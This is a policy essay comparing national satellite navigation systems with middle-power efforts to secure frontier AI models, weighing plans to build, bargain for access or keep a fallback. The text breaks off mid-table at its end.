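# What sovereign satellite navigation programmes suggest about middle-power frontier AI efforts

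## How navigation signals and AI models are supplied, and how each can be cut off

A satellite navigation system is a set of satellites that broadcast timed signals, which a receiver uses to work out its position and the time. The American system, the Global Positioning System (GPS), began as a military project in the early 1970s and is now free for anyone to use. Russia, China, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea have all built or begun their own systems. Several did so partly because the United States could degrade or withhold GPS.

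Governments outside the United States and China now face a similar question about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They mostly rent these models from American firms. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic, one of these firms, to switch off its two best models for everyone; the controls lasted 19 days. How much these governments can learn from the satellite programmes depends partly on what the supplier sends and what it takes to stop sending it.

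Denial, in both fields, is a deliberate act by a supplier or its government that withholds or degrades a service for some or all users. It differs from an accidental outage, such as a failed satellite or a crashed data centre, and from jamming by a third party, such as a hostile army drowning out GPS with radio noise. A remedy for one may do little about another. For example, Galileo, the European system, protects Europeans much better against an American decision to deny GPS than against a jammer, because its main open signal has the same centre frequency as the main GPS signal.

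### From a time stamp to a position

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. The receiver subtracts the time stamp in the signal from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *Galileo* (2023), compares this method to counting the seconds between lightning and thunder. Galileo's satellites orbit 23,222 km up, and their signals take about a twelfth of a second to reach the ground.

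Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, so a clock error of one nanosecond makes the measured distance wrong by that much. An error of three nanoseconds makes it wrong by nearly a metre, and an error of a full second by 300,000 km, most of the distance to the Moon.

One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. A second sphere cuts the first in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. So three satellites would do if the receiver kept perfect time. It doesn't, because nobody puts an atomic clock in a phone, and the error in its cheap clock shifts every measured distance by the same amount. For a satellite at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) and a receiver at (x, y, z), the measured distance is

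dᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. That leaves four unknowns, x, y, z and b, and so the receiver needs four satellites. ESA counts them off in the same way: one each for latitude, longitude and altitude, and another to synchronise the timing. Solving for b also gives the receiver the exact time, which is why telephone networks, banks and electricity grids use these satellites as clocks.

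The satellites' clocks drift slightly. Ground stations around the world track the drift, and Galileo's operators send up corrections that the satellites rebroadcast at least every 100 minutes. An owner therefore has to run a daily service, with ground stations and staff, long after the last launch.

GPS satellites fly about 20,200 km up and circle the Earth twice a day, so none of them stays over one place. Each is above the horizon for roughly 38% of the Earth's surface, so 24 of them would put about nine in view of an average spot. But a receiver needs four in view at all times, wherever it is, and hills or buildings often block satellites low in the sky. The US government's *Space Segment* describes an arrangement of six orbital planes with four slots in each, which keeps at least four satellites in view from virtually any point on the planet. The US Space Force has flown 31 for well over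 a decade, which leaves it some spares.

A country that wants its own global coverage must pay for most of a constellation before the system can work without help from others. With twelve satellites, an average of between four and five would be in view, and many users would often have too few to determine their position. A regional system can work with about seven, because its owner can choose orbits that keep them over one part of the world.

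### Open and encrypted signals

Most systems broadcast at least an open signal, for which anyone can build a receiver, and an encrypted one for users the owner has authorised, mostly armed forces and security services. When the United States still added a deliberate error to the civilian GPS signal, the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) put accuracy at 100 metres for civilians and 16 metres for the US military, its allies and a few other authorised users.

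The lock depends on how a receiver measures a signal's travel time. Each satellite transmits a long coded sequence. The receiver generates its own copy and shifts it until the two line up, and the size of the shift gives the travel time. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) gives the figures for GPS. The civilian code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible positions, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The older military code repeats every seven days and has roughly six trillion. Its length makes it hard to find, and it is encrypted, so a receiver without the key cannot generate the copy it needs. The newer military signal, M-code, also puts its power on either side of the civilian frequency, so American forces can jam the civilian signal in a war zone and keep using their own.

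Galileo has the same division. The EU's space programme agency, EUSPA, lists an Open Service, free worldwide, and an encrypted Public Regulated Service for governments, meant for security and defence. EU Space's *Galileo Public Regulated Service* describes the encrypted signals as highly resistant to jamming and to spoofing, in which a false signal imitates a real one. Peter B. de Selding's *EU Commission expects Galileo PRS signal accreditation 'soon'* reported in January 2026 that governments still could not use the service, ten years after Galileo began operating. In June 2026 EUSPA's board approved a reorganisation meant partly to bring it to its initial operational stage.

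These are the systems outside the United States, with the one that Britain gave up:

| System | Owner | Coverage | Start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Russia | Global | First satellite 1982; first full constellation 1995 | Operating |
| BeiDou | China | Global | First satellite 2000; global service 2020 | Operating |
| Galileo | European Union | Global | Initial services 2016 | Open Service operating; encrypted service still in preparation at mid-year |
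| NavIC | India | India and about 1,500 km around it | First satellite 2013 | Fewer working satellites than the seven planned |
| QZSS | Japan | Japan, East Asia and Oceania | First satellite 2010; four-satellite service 2018 | Operating; expansion to seven satellites unfinished |
| KPS | South Korea | Korean peninsula and surroundings (planned) | Full service planned for 2035 | In development |
| British system | United Kingdom | Global (planned) | Never launched | Cancelled in 2020 |

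### How a frontier model reaches its users

To train an AI model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, while software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines weights as the learned parameters that determine how the model behaves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis by two specialists at the University of Surrey, describes a cluster of 100,000 processors as the working unit for frontier training in 2026 and puts its capital cost at three to five billion dollars.

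Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. It also needs chips for as long as people use the model, but serving any one customer takes far fewer than training does.

Developers supply models in two main ways. In the first, the weights stay on servers owned by the developer or a partner cloud company, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Nearly everyone outside the United States uses the best American models this way. Customers who buy through a cloud platform can still be cut off, because the platform can offer a model only while the developer is free to supply it.

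A developer can also release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone may download and run them. The Chinese firm Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips. A ministry that has the file but no such machines would have to rent them, and if it rented them abroad, it would again be sending requests to someone else's servers.

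A receiver generally needs signals from four satellites to fix its position, so half a global constellation leaves many users without a fix. AI has no equivalent minimum, and a weaker model still answers questions, some of them well. A fallback is a lesser capability under national control, for use if the foreign service becomes unavailable. It is therefore a more natural idea in AI than in navigation.

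### Refusing a broadcast and refusing an account

Receivers send nothing back to a navigation satellite, so its owner does not know who is using the open signal and cannot refuse it to a particular receiver. The owner can degrade the signal worldwide, as the United States did until May 2000, or jam it over a particular area, at some risk to its own side's receivers. It can also encrypt a signal and choose who gets the keys. An allied army that relies on encrypted GPS therefore depends on American goodwill in a way that a hiker using the open signal on a phone does not.

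A hosted model is closer to the allied army's case. Every request arrives through an account, and the company can refuse that account, slow it down or send its questions elsewhere. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Chicago Policy Review, contrasts a fighter aircraft, which is largely fixed once the buyer has it, with a hosted model, which the supplier can keep monitoring, change or revoke. The supplier can also give worse service on particular subjects. Porteous and Kaplan give the example of Anthropic's Fable, which passes certain questions about cyberattacks or pathogens to a less capable model.

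An AI supplier can only be as selective as its records allow. An account may come with a payment card and an email address, but neither establishes the user's nationality. When the June 2026 order required Anthropic to refuse foreign nationals, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to an article in Lawfare, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The first denial of this kind was therefore as indiscriminate as degrading a broadcast. An AI company can fix this by checking identities, whereas a satellite owner has no way to see who is using an open signal.

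Once a user has a copy of a model's published weights and the machines to run it, no supplier can take it back. A government can still close the download site, forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host the model, or stop the developer from publishing the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves and to own enough computing power to run them. Chatham House adds that relying on other people's open models, such as those of China's DeepSeek or America's Meta, may still be a form of dependence. Navigation signals can't be stored for later use, so a country that loses access to a foreign system needs another one already in orbit.

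### Which countries are middle powers

In AI, a middle power is a country or bloc other than the United States and China with enough money, skill or market size to affect how others build or use the technology. Chatham House describes a similar group of countries, which cannot compete with those two in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines middle powers more precisely, as jurisdictions that matter as markets, regional powers or regulators but host no frontier developer.

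France and Canada are awkward cases under that test. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues keep the two countries on the list only because, by outside estimates in July 2026, neither firm had used enough computing power to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which comes from a Californian law. That threshold suits a study of regulation better than a question about building frontier models, because a middle power that built one would no longer count as a middle power. On the broader definition, France would still be a middle power if Mistral crossed the threshold. A fixed number of operations also gets easier to reach every year, so a firm could pass it while falling further behind the leaders.

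The EU is also hard to classify. It owns and funds Galileo as a bloc, and Schwab and colleagues count it as a single jurisdiction, but Mistral is a French company, and member states control much of the money and electricity that a European frontier model would need. Britain has a frontier laboratory in the sense that DeepMind began in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it.

Russia and China hardly count as middle powers in satellite navigation. Both were military rivals of the United States, with strong reasons to want their own signal whatever Washington promised, and China is now one of the two leading producers of AI. Their programmes are poor evidence about what an American ally should do, but much better evidence about how long a latecomer takes to reach global coverage, what happens to a constellation when funding stops, and whether a country can build one in stages. Leaving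 them out would also make Galileo the only non-American system with global coverage in the comparison.

### Who has compared GPS with AI

Woodward and Rogoyski compared satellite navigation with AI in August 2026, in a short passage on earlier attempts to control strategic technologies. They write that the mere possibility of losing GPS led both allies and rivals to build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They infer that when one state controls a capability everyone needs, even its allies will duplicate it, because no assurance is ever fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI, since the capability belongs to private firms that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government. They advise producer states to study why Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

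They consider training frontier models unrealistic for countries with little or no existing capability, and they call the prospect of many states trying a "wasteful scramble". The lesson they draw from satellite navigation is diplomatic. They think dependent states should get enforceable guarantees of access, because weak guarantees led to Galileo.

The passage offers little evidence about motives. Its only reference is a US government page about the past degradation of the civilian GPS signal, which cannot show why the EU, Russia or China paid for their own systems. The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982, during the Cold War, so worry about a degraded civilian service can hardly have started that programme. The point about private ownership is also less one-sided than it looks because, as the paper notes elsewhere, American labs earn a growing share of their revenue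 abroad and have strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreigners. The paper's answer is that a government order overrode that interest in June 2026. That is true, but it means the credibility problem lies with the government, as it did for GPS.

Porteous and Kaplan, writing in September 2026, compare GPS and AI from the supplier's side. They argue that the United States stopped degrading GPS because civilian engineers had found ways around the error, industry and even American soldiers had come to rely on civilian receivers, and the Pentagon had learned to jam the signal locally instead. They regard the old policy as a useful stopgap, and suggest that lasting control over AI will also be targeted, through identity checks on customers, refusal of particular users, and monitoring at the point of access.

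If they are right, foreign customers have some reason to worry. Degrading GPS for the whole world also hurt American users, which was part of why Washington gave it up. Refusing AI accounts to one country would hurt the United States much less, so the threat would be easier to carry out. But Porteous and Kaplan also point out that GPS had a single government owner, while more than a dozen AI labs around the world have models not far behind the best, so a country that lost one supplier could turn to another.

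## The case for middle powers building their own frontier model

The argument for building has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI becomes decisive for economic and military strength.
2. Weaker models are poor substitutes for it.
3. The US government cannot bind itself to keep supplying it.
4. Therefore a country must own a frontier model or accept dependence on a country that does.

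The fullest version of this case is *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay that Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote within days of the June 2026 directive. It relies on all three premises. If they hold, Leicht writes, countries without their own frontier systems are "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control them". He thinks people dispute only the premises, not the logic, and says he has disputed the premises himself.

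In an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, Leicht told Reed (2026) that he expects a lead of a few months to compound as research and manufacturing speed up. The country with the better model would bring out a better product, collect data on how it performs, feed the data back into the model and start the next round while its rivals were still on the last one. He said the lead might not be decisive in slow industries. If a new material takes 24 months to reach the production line, hearing about it a little late makes little difference. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues more narrowly that frontier access matters where rivals can exploit small gaps, chiefly in national security and in markets where the leader takes most of the sales.

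Leicht argues that a "fast-follower", a country that settles for a model slightly behind the best, would find that this strategy fails exactly when it needs it. Followers learn by using the leading models and often by training on their answers (distillation). If the US government cut off access to the best models, followers could do neither, while American labs would go on using their unreleased models to build better ones. If it kept allowing sales, a country could import the best models and save the cost of building its own. Leicht's argument does not cover a short or partial cut-off, in which a model six months behind would be worth a good deal.

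*Against Comparative Advantage* adds reasons not to rely on other developers' open-weight models. Anyone who spends billions on a model has to earn the money back, which is a reason to keep it closed, as Alibaba did with its two latest Qwen models. American companies won't publish weights that compete with their own paid products. Chinese weights might carry hidden backdoors, which nobody can yet reliably rule out, and that risk is least acceptable to a government in the fields where frontier capability matters most.

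The third premise is about commitment, so it can be true even if Washington never cuts anyone off again. Leicht describes a volatile executive and a Congress too paralysed to restrain it, and doubts that commercial interest binds such a government. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle relied on the same premise a year before the directive. She argued in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, 2025) that doubts about American technology companies would persist even if the Trump administration reversed its trade policies overnight.

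### Chirac, Macron and vassalage

French presidents have made a similar argument about both technologies, using the same word, "vassal". In December 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, had written to his European counterparts, apparently to stop Galileo, and Britain, Germany and the Netherlands were stalling over funding. Jacques Chirac then warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*. In the same speech, for the French space agency's fortieth anniversary, he complained that the United States spent six times as much public money on space as Europe did (Agence Europe, 2001). The Financial Times report (Dombey, 2001) ties the warning to space spending as a whole, with Galileo as his main example.

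Emmanuel Macron has used the word "vassal" about AI too. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025 he said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", as quoted in Chatham House's paper on sovereign AI. That November he told a summit in Berlin that Europe must not become a vassal of American and Chinese technology companies and that "we clearly want to design our own solutions", according to Daily Sabah's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025). A week after the June 2026 directive, he warned the French against becoming consumers of a technology made by others, as Lellouche (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*. Most recently, on 2 December 2026, the Élysée announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in sovereign AI, alongside its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

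Both presidents treat dependence as a harm in itself. Even while its access continues, a dependent country has to consider its provider's wishes before refusing it anything. On this view, neither a low chance of being denied access nor a forecast that the project will lose money settles the matter. France applied this reasoning to Galileo, and *The Politics of Galileo* (Lembke, 2001) records its position that Europe should not subject the project to detailed cost analyses. The European Commission then put the cost of building Galileo at €3.25 billion. It is much harder to ask a finance ministry to skip the cost analysis for the sums Leicht has in mind.

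Chirac also had a particular system to defend, whereas Macron mostly proposes favouring European suppliers. In his summit address, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he urged European companies to buy European when a good product exists at home. That would help Mistral whether or not it caught up with the American labs. Macron's remarks support the third premise, but someone could agree with all of them and still be content with a weaker model.

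### Steel, aircraft and latecomers

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that a middle power could build a frontier model. Advocates use industrial history to argue that it could.

*Against Comparative Advantage* recounts how the World Bank advised South Korea in 1969 to put machinery ahead of iron and steel. The Bank argued from comparative advantage that the country would do better to make other things and import its steel. South Korea lacked iron ore and had little domestic demand, and the largest market nearby already bought from Japan's Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world. The Bank's verdict led the US Export-Import Bank to refuse a loan for a new steelworks, the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO), but the South Korean government went ahead. By 1981 the World Bank was describing POSCO as the world's most efficient steelmaker, and by 1985 its costs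 were below Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's. In 1986 POSCO signed a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. In a 1991 retrospective the Bank admitted that it had not expected South Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage.

The essay argues that comparative advantage is partly a result of earlier investment. Japan and Germany now lack the chips, researchers and capital for frontier AI, but that may only be because they haven't yet made the investment. The author finds the usual dismissals of national models uncomfortably similar to the World Bank's advice, and admits to having once dismissed them too, when the taskforce decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money.

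POSCO shows that expert advice of this kind can be badly wrong. It shows less about how often such projects succeed, because the essay picks a famous success and leaves out the failures. Twelve years also passed between the Bank's verdict and its praise. A wait that long is a bigger problem for a frontier model, which can lose its lead within months, than for a good steel mill, which stays useful for decades. The essay accepts most of the premises of the case for building a frontier model but doesn't propose a race to the frontier. It recommends state-backed labs that improve on the best open models and provide an "always-on fallback", with access to American models still the priority.

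The other favourite precedent is Airbus, which France and Germany set up in 1970, with Britain and Spain joining later, because their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. Governments paid for much of the early development and promised orders, and each country specialised. Britain made the wings, for example, and Germany the fuselage. *Airbus for AI*, by Tan, Jackson, Coyle and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Public AI Company" on similar lines. Each member country would put forward a national lab or a firm such as Mistral or Cohere. The members would share computing power, the costly first stage of training (pre-training) and a single product. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in its own data centres.

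*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why countries should share the training of a model but run inference themselves. Training is like writing a book, with one large cost however many people read it, and inference is like printing copies, which each country can do for itself. This arrangement also reduces the risk of relying on consortium partners, who might prove no more reliable than Washington. If every member holds a copy of the weights, none can take the current model away from another, though a dispute could still prevent them from training the next one. The article is less convincing on talent. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left those countries for American labs.

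Tan and colleagues want to start small, with two labs, ten people and about $150,000 of computing time. They think this team could build a first product on existing open models in three months. They warn against permanent national quotas and cite Galileo as a project delayed by budget disputes among member states. Their market forecast is nearly the opposite of Leicht's. They expect language models to become a commodity, driving private firms out of pre-training and leaving room for a public company. Leicht's plan is worth its price only if the best models stay scarce and their owners guard them closely, so a government can't use both forecasts to justify the same project.

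### Leicht's Moonshot plan

Leicht assumes that the only proven route to the frontier is the compute-intensive one American labs have taken, and he thinks no single middle power could pay for it. He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders of a joint effort, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Europe would contribute money and industry, Canada and Britain researchers, and Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain. Countries with spare land and electricity would host data centres. Other states could buy guaranteed access at a tier below membership, without full voting rights.

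The members would own a company run much like an American lab, with a small group of leading researchers in charge and offices in several cities. It would buy the useful parts of firms such as Mistral and Cohere but drop their management structures, because Leicht thinks top researchers believe these firms have already failed. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company and keep officials out of its technical work. The public would carry the early risk and own the lab, and could sell part of it later.

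Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, made up as follows:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American labs | $65 billion |
| Existing supercomputers and rented chips, for use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
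| Purchase of roughly half of the existing middle-power AI sector | $25 billion |
| Power generation and grid improvements | $10 billion |
| Electricity and other energy running costs | $3 billion |
| American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These lines add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. More than half is for computing, with each Nvidia Blackwell AI chip costing nearly $100,000, including its share of the building and equipment. Leicht estimated the number of chips by assuming that the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab has already scheduled. It would serve fewer customers than such a lab but might need more chips for research. He says he is no expert on data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

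Some of the smaller figures are imprecise. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to less than half that over four years. The error hardly affects the total, but he expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch.

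Leicht offers the plan on the condition that the three premises hold. He says some readers will take it as a plan to send to their superiors, and others as a reductio ad absurdum showing that AI sovereignty would require things no government will ever do. He himself prefers deals for access to American models as long as such deals work, and he told Reed that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay its share. He is firm only in rejecting a cheaper version, because he thinks a project that spent a fifth of the money and ended up a year behind would fail at its one purpose.

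### American pressure on the coalition

The plan is most vulnerable to the US government, which it is meant to guard against. The project needs American chips and, at first, American coding agents, the AI systems that now do much of the programming in a frontier lab. The US government could block both. Leicht's defence against a chip embargo is what he calls a coercion shield. If the United States stopped chip sales, the coalition would withhold things that American chip supply depends on, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which would suffer first, would lobby the White House to let the sales continue. He calls this a highly risky bet because it uses up leverage that the same countries could have used to secure access.

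The United States could also deal with the members one at a time. In Leicht's example, it offers Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls on condition that Britain leaves. Threats could work too, even ones unrelated to AI. The United States could impose tariffs or share less intelligence, including on Ukraine, and Leicht concedes that no clever AI policy would protect Europeans against that.

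Leicht's remedy for defection is to have members commit most of the money, staff and data-centre access in advance, in a form they cannot take back if they leave. Limits on withdrawing shares early would also deter members from leaving, since they would lose what they had put in. To draw a member away, an American offer would then have to be worth more than its stake in a future frontier lab, and the remaining members could continue with the money it left behind. The arrangement protects money better than data centres, because a government that left could still use its police to close those on its soil. It also does nothing about countries that never join. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on, given their need for American security guarantees, and his remedy would require them to give up control of the money before the project had produced a model.

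## The case for bargaining for access and keeping a fallback

Leicht's Moonshot plan would commit about $500 billion of mostly public money before anyone knew whether it would work. Other writers propose cheaper responses to the same dependence. Governments could concentrate on using AI well, bargain for guaranteed access to American models, or keep a weaker model ready in case access ends. They could do all three, and several people, including Leicht, have argued for more than one.

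### Adoption first

The adoption-first argument is that a country gains more from using AI than from building it. Some of its most persistent advocates write for Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy. In *The smart second mover*, the economist Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2025) gave two reasons for not competing to build models. First, nobody knows which part of the AI industry will keep the profits, so spending on models is a bet that model builders will. Second, Europe would probably lose, because its energy costs two to three times as much as America's, its planning rules block construction and its labour laws make failed ventures expensive. They compare Europe with 19th-century Germany and America, which were large enough to profit from technology that Britain had developed first.

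The plan depends on suppliers competing with one another. It would have the EU require that models sold in Europe use standard interfaces and that customers can take their data when they leave. Its precedent is an EU payments law that made banks open their systems to outsiders. As a result, new financial firms grew up without anyone having to build a new bank.

*Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (Pieter Garicano and Grimm, 2026), published soon after the June 2026 directive, argues more bluntly that poor countries have always caught up by importing foreign technology. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the 20th century trying to replace imports with their own products, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. South Korea is an awkward example, since it also built the POSCO steelworks against the World Bank's advice.

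They also point to challengers that had plenty of money and failed. Meta was due to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, and still could not catch up with the leading labs. European governments have failed too. In 2005 France and Germany set out to build Quaero, a search engine to rival Google, but they disagreed, Germany split off its own project, Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013.

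Quaero is good evidence that a joint European technology project can collapse over a quarrel, even with much less at stake than $500 billion. European governments also quarrelled over Galileo, though, and it now works. Quaero is weaker evidence about whether a European model would be worth having, because a search engine has to win users from Google every day, while a fallback only has to work when the foreign service doesn't.

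Pieter Garicano and Grimm accept one of Leicht's premises, that weaker models are poor substitutes. They argue that in a lawsuit or a financial trade the side with a slightly better tool can win everything, so "the second mover earns nothing", and they note that Mistral's reported revenue is less than one per cent of Anthropic's. They conclude that a European lab would spend billions without earning income. They accept the resulting dependence because they think Europe already depends on American software in the same way, and that this has served Europeans fairly well.

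Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo reject that premise. In *Three theses on AI value capture* (spring 2026), they argue that a six-month-old model is nearly as useful as the latest one in most organisations. For example, a tax authority looking for fraud can already use a current model to compare declarations and pick out odd ones. But officials must still justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, which a better model barely speeds up. They also think labs will struggle to charge high prices, because customers can switch supplier by changing a setting. A popular Chinese open-weight model cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

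They still want middle powers to pay for a shared open-weight model "one or two steps behind the frontier", even though they expect models to become a cheap commodity soon, because they might be wrong. The shared model would be insurance in case Washington rationed access or one company cornered the market, and it would keep prices down in the meantime. They call it "probably affordable" but give no budget, only a comparison of private AI investment in 2025, which was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the Chinese figure omits much state-directed money, so it is a poor guide to what a near-frontier model costs.

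### Bargaining with chokepoints

A chokepoint is a position in a supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The best-known example is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. Ward-Jackson's *The Future's Not Set* (2026), a reply to Leicht, proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and use them to negotiate access to American models. It lists six, taken from an article by Judith Dada in The Economist: ASML in the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, chipmaking equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain.

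This would cost much less than the Moonshot because the assets already exist. Governments would not have to raise $500 billion, and there is no risk that the engineering fails. Under both plans, as Ward-Jackson admits, the United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a separate deal. He treats this as a reason to bargain first. If the coalition breaks, governments will have learned, without spending much, that it could not have sustained the Moonshot either. If it holds but the talks fail, the same alliance can start building.

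The test run could weaken the chokepoints, though, because an open threat to use them would give American companies a reason to look for substitutes. Leicht's coalition would need those same chokepoints to protect its supply of chips.

The Netherlands has already learned how much bargaining power ASML gives it. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute who signs as Dylan, draws on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about talks held between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling its older deep ultraviolet machines to China. The Dutch were reluctant, and at first they seemed to win concessions. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, before asking allies to follow, and a senior official called this a down payment. ASML also kept shipping machines to China for months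 after the two governments made a deal.

The Dutch got little. The Americans wanted the October 2022 controls anyway, and the two sides had agreed the delay in advance. When Washington decided that the Dutch controls covered too few machines, it claimed jurisdiction over more of them. The Americans had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and no former American official named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. The Dutch could hardly threaten to stop deliveries, because ASML needs American technology too. For example, its San Diego subsidiary makes the light source for its best machines.

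Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things to have real leverage:

1. It controls something the great power cannot easily replace.
2. The great power would lose more than the middle power if supplies stopped.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, including in other fields such as finance and defence, for as long as the dispute lasts.

ASML meets only the first condition. Former officials may understate how much an ally influenced them, and these talks were about sales to China, not access to AI. Still, the American government at the time wanted to treat its allies well. Ward-Jackson accepts that ASML alone gained the Dutch almost nothing, but replies that nobody has tried pooling leverage. A coalition would help most with the third condition, because the United States would have to retaliate against several countries at once.

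Brookings advises middle powers not to use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects Washington to react even to a careful coalition, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip sales or by using security ties to discourage members. One sign of this is a draft State Department letter to governments that Reuters described in August 2026. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, rules out joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether or when the letter would be sent.

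### Trading data-centre sites for access

Europe could also offer land and electricity. RAND Europe (2025) recommended "strategic indispensability", which means building AI infrastructure so that the EU can negotiate continued access to models and computing power. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of investors, AI researchers and policy analysts, makes the best-known proposal of this kind. It calls for Europe to build tens of gigawatts of data centres with American companies. In return, the data centres would stay under European jurisdiction and Europe would get guaranteed access to frontier models.

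The most detailed criticism comes from Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*. The plan would give Europe 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2031. On the scenario's assumptions, that means about 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today, and 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. Kaltheuner argues that a build-out this large makes sense only if Europeans mainly want to run American models on American clouds, and compares it to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". Europe would also have to outbid its coalition partners for scarce chips, probably with tax breaks and looser environmental rules.

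Kaltheuner doubts the guarantee most of all. In the scenario, a shortage leads the United States to start rationing AI by country in 2029 and halve the computing power that most of Europe gets from American clouds. Kaltheuner argues that no legal promise could have prevented this. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Europe in the scenario had ignored the scenario's recommendations and had nothing to trade. But the same shortage would tempt Washington to break a promise to a Europe that had followed them.

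The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) collects the arguments for hosting compute in Europe. American developers are running into limits on power and building permits at home, so they have a reason to want European sites. Those sites are worth more in a negotiation when the market is tighter. In a crisis, machines on European soil could also keep hospitals and defence systems running.

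That last argument holds only if the government has a model as well as machines. Developers may refuse to store their best weights in Europe if they fear theft. A government that took over the building would then find chips but no frontier model, and would need an open-weight model to run on them. The Future Society lists whether anyone can get access in exchange for computing power as a question for further research.

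### Keeping a fallback

A country that relies on adoption and bargaining has little to use if its access ends. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) raised this objection to Luis Garicano's approach in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, a month before the directive. They propose "AI latency", the ability to build a good-enough model quickly in a crisis. They model this on Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but could arm itself fairly fast using its large civilian nuclear industry, stocks of separated plutonium and expertise.

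In normal times, a group of willing countries would run a permanent programme that adapts the best open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION does with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They would share datasets and computing power, train specialists in every stage of model building, and get government offices used to switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction, so they would not spend the first weeks arguing about whether to act. Until then, the engineers would have useful work adapting models for local companies.

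Ward-Jackson and McBride don't estimate what the crisis build would cost or how long it would take, and the nuclear comparison makes it look better than it is. A Japanese bomb would deter an attacker even if American bombs were better, but the value of a model built in a crisis depends on how well it works. Building it would also require chips that the United States might withhold during the same crisis, so most of the computing power has to be in place beforehand.

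Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, written before the directive, relies more on contracts. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with several AI developers, covering both their own use and the terms that their companies get. He distinguishes three dangers for an importer, each with its own remedy:

| Danger | Leicht's comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
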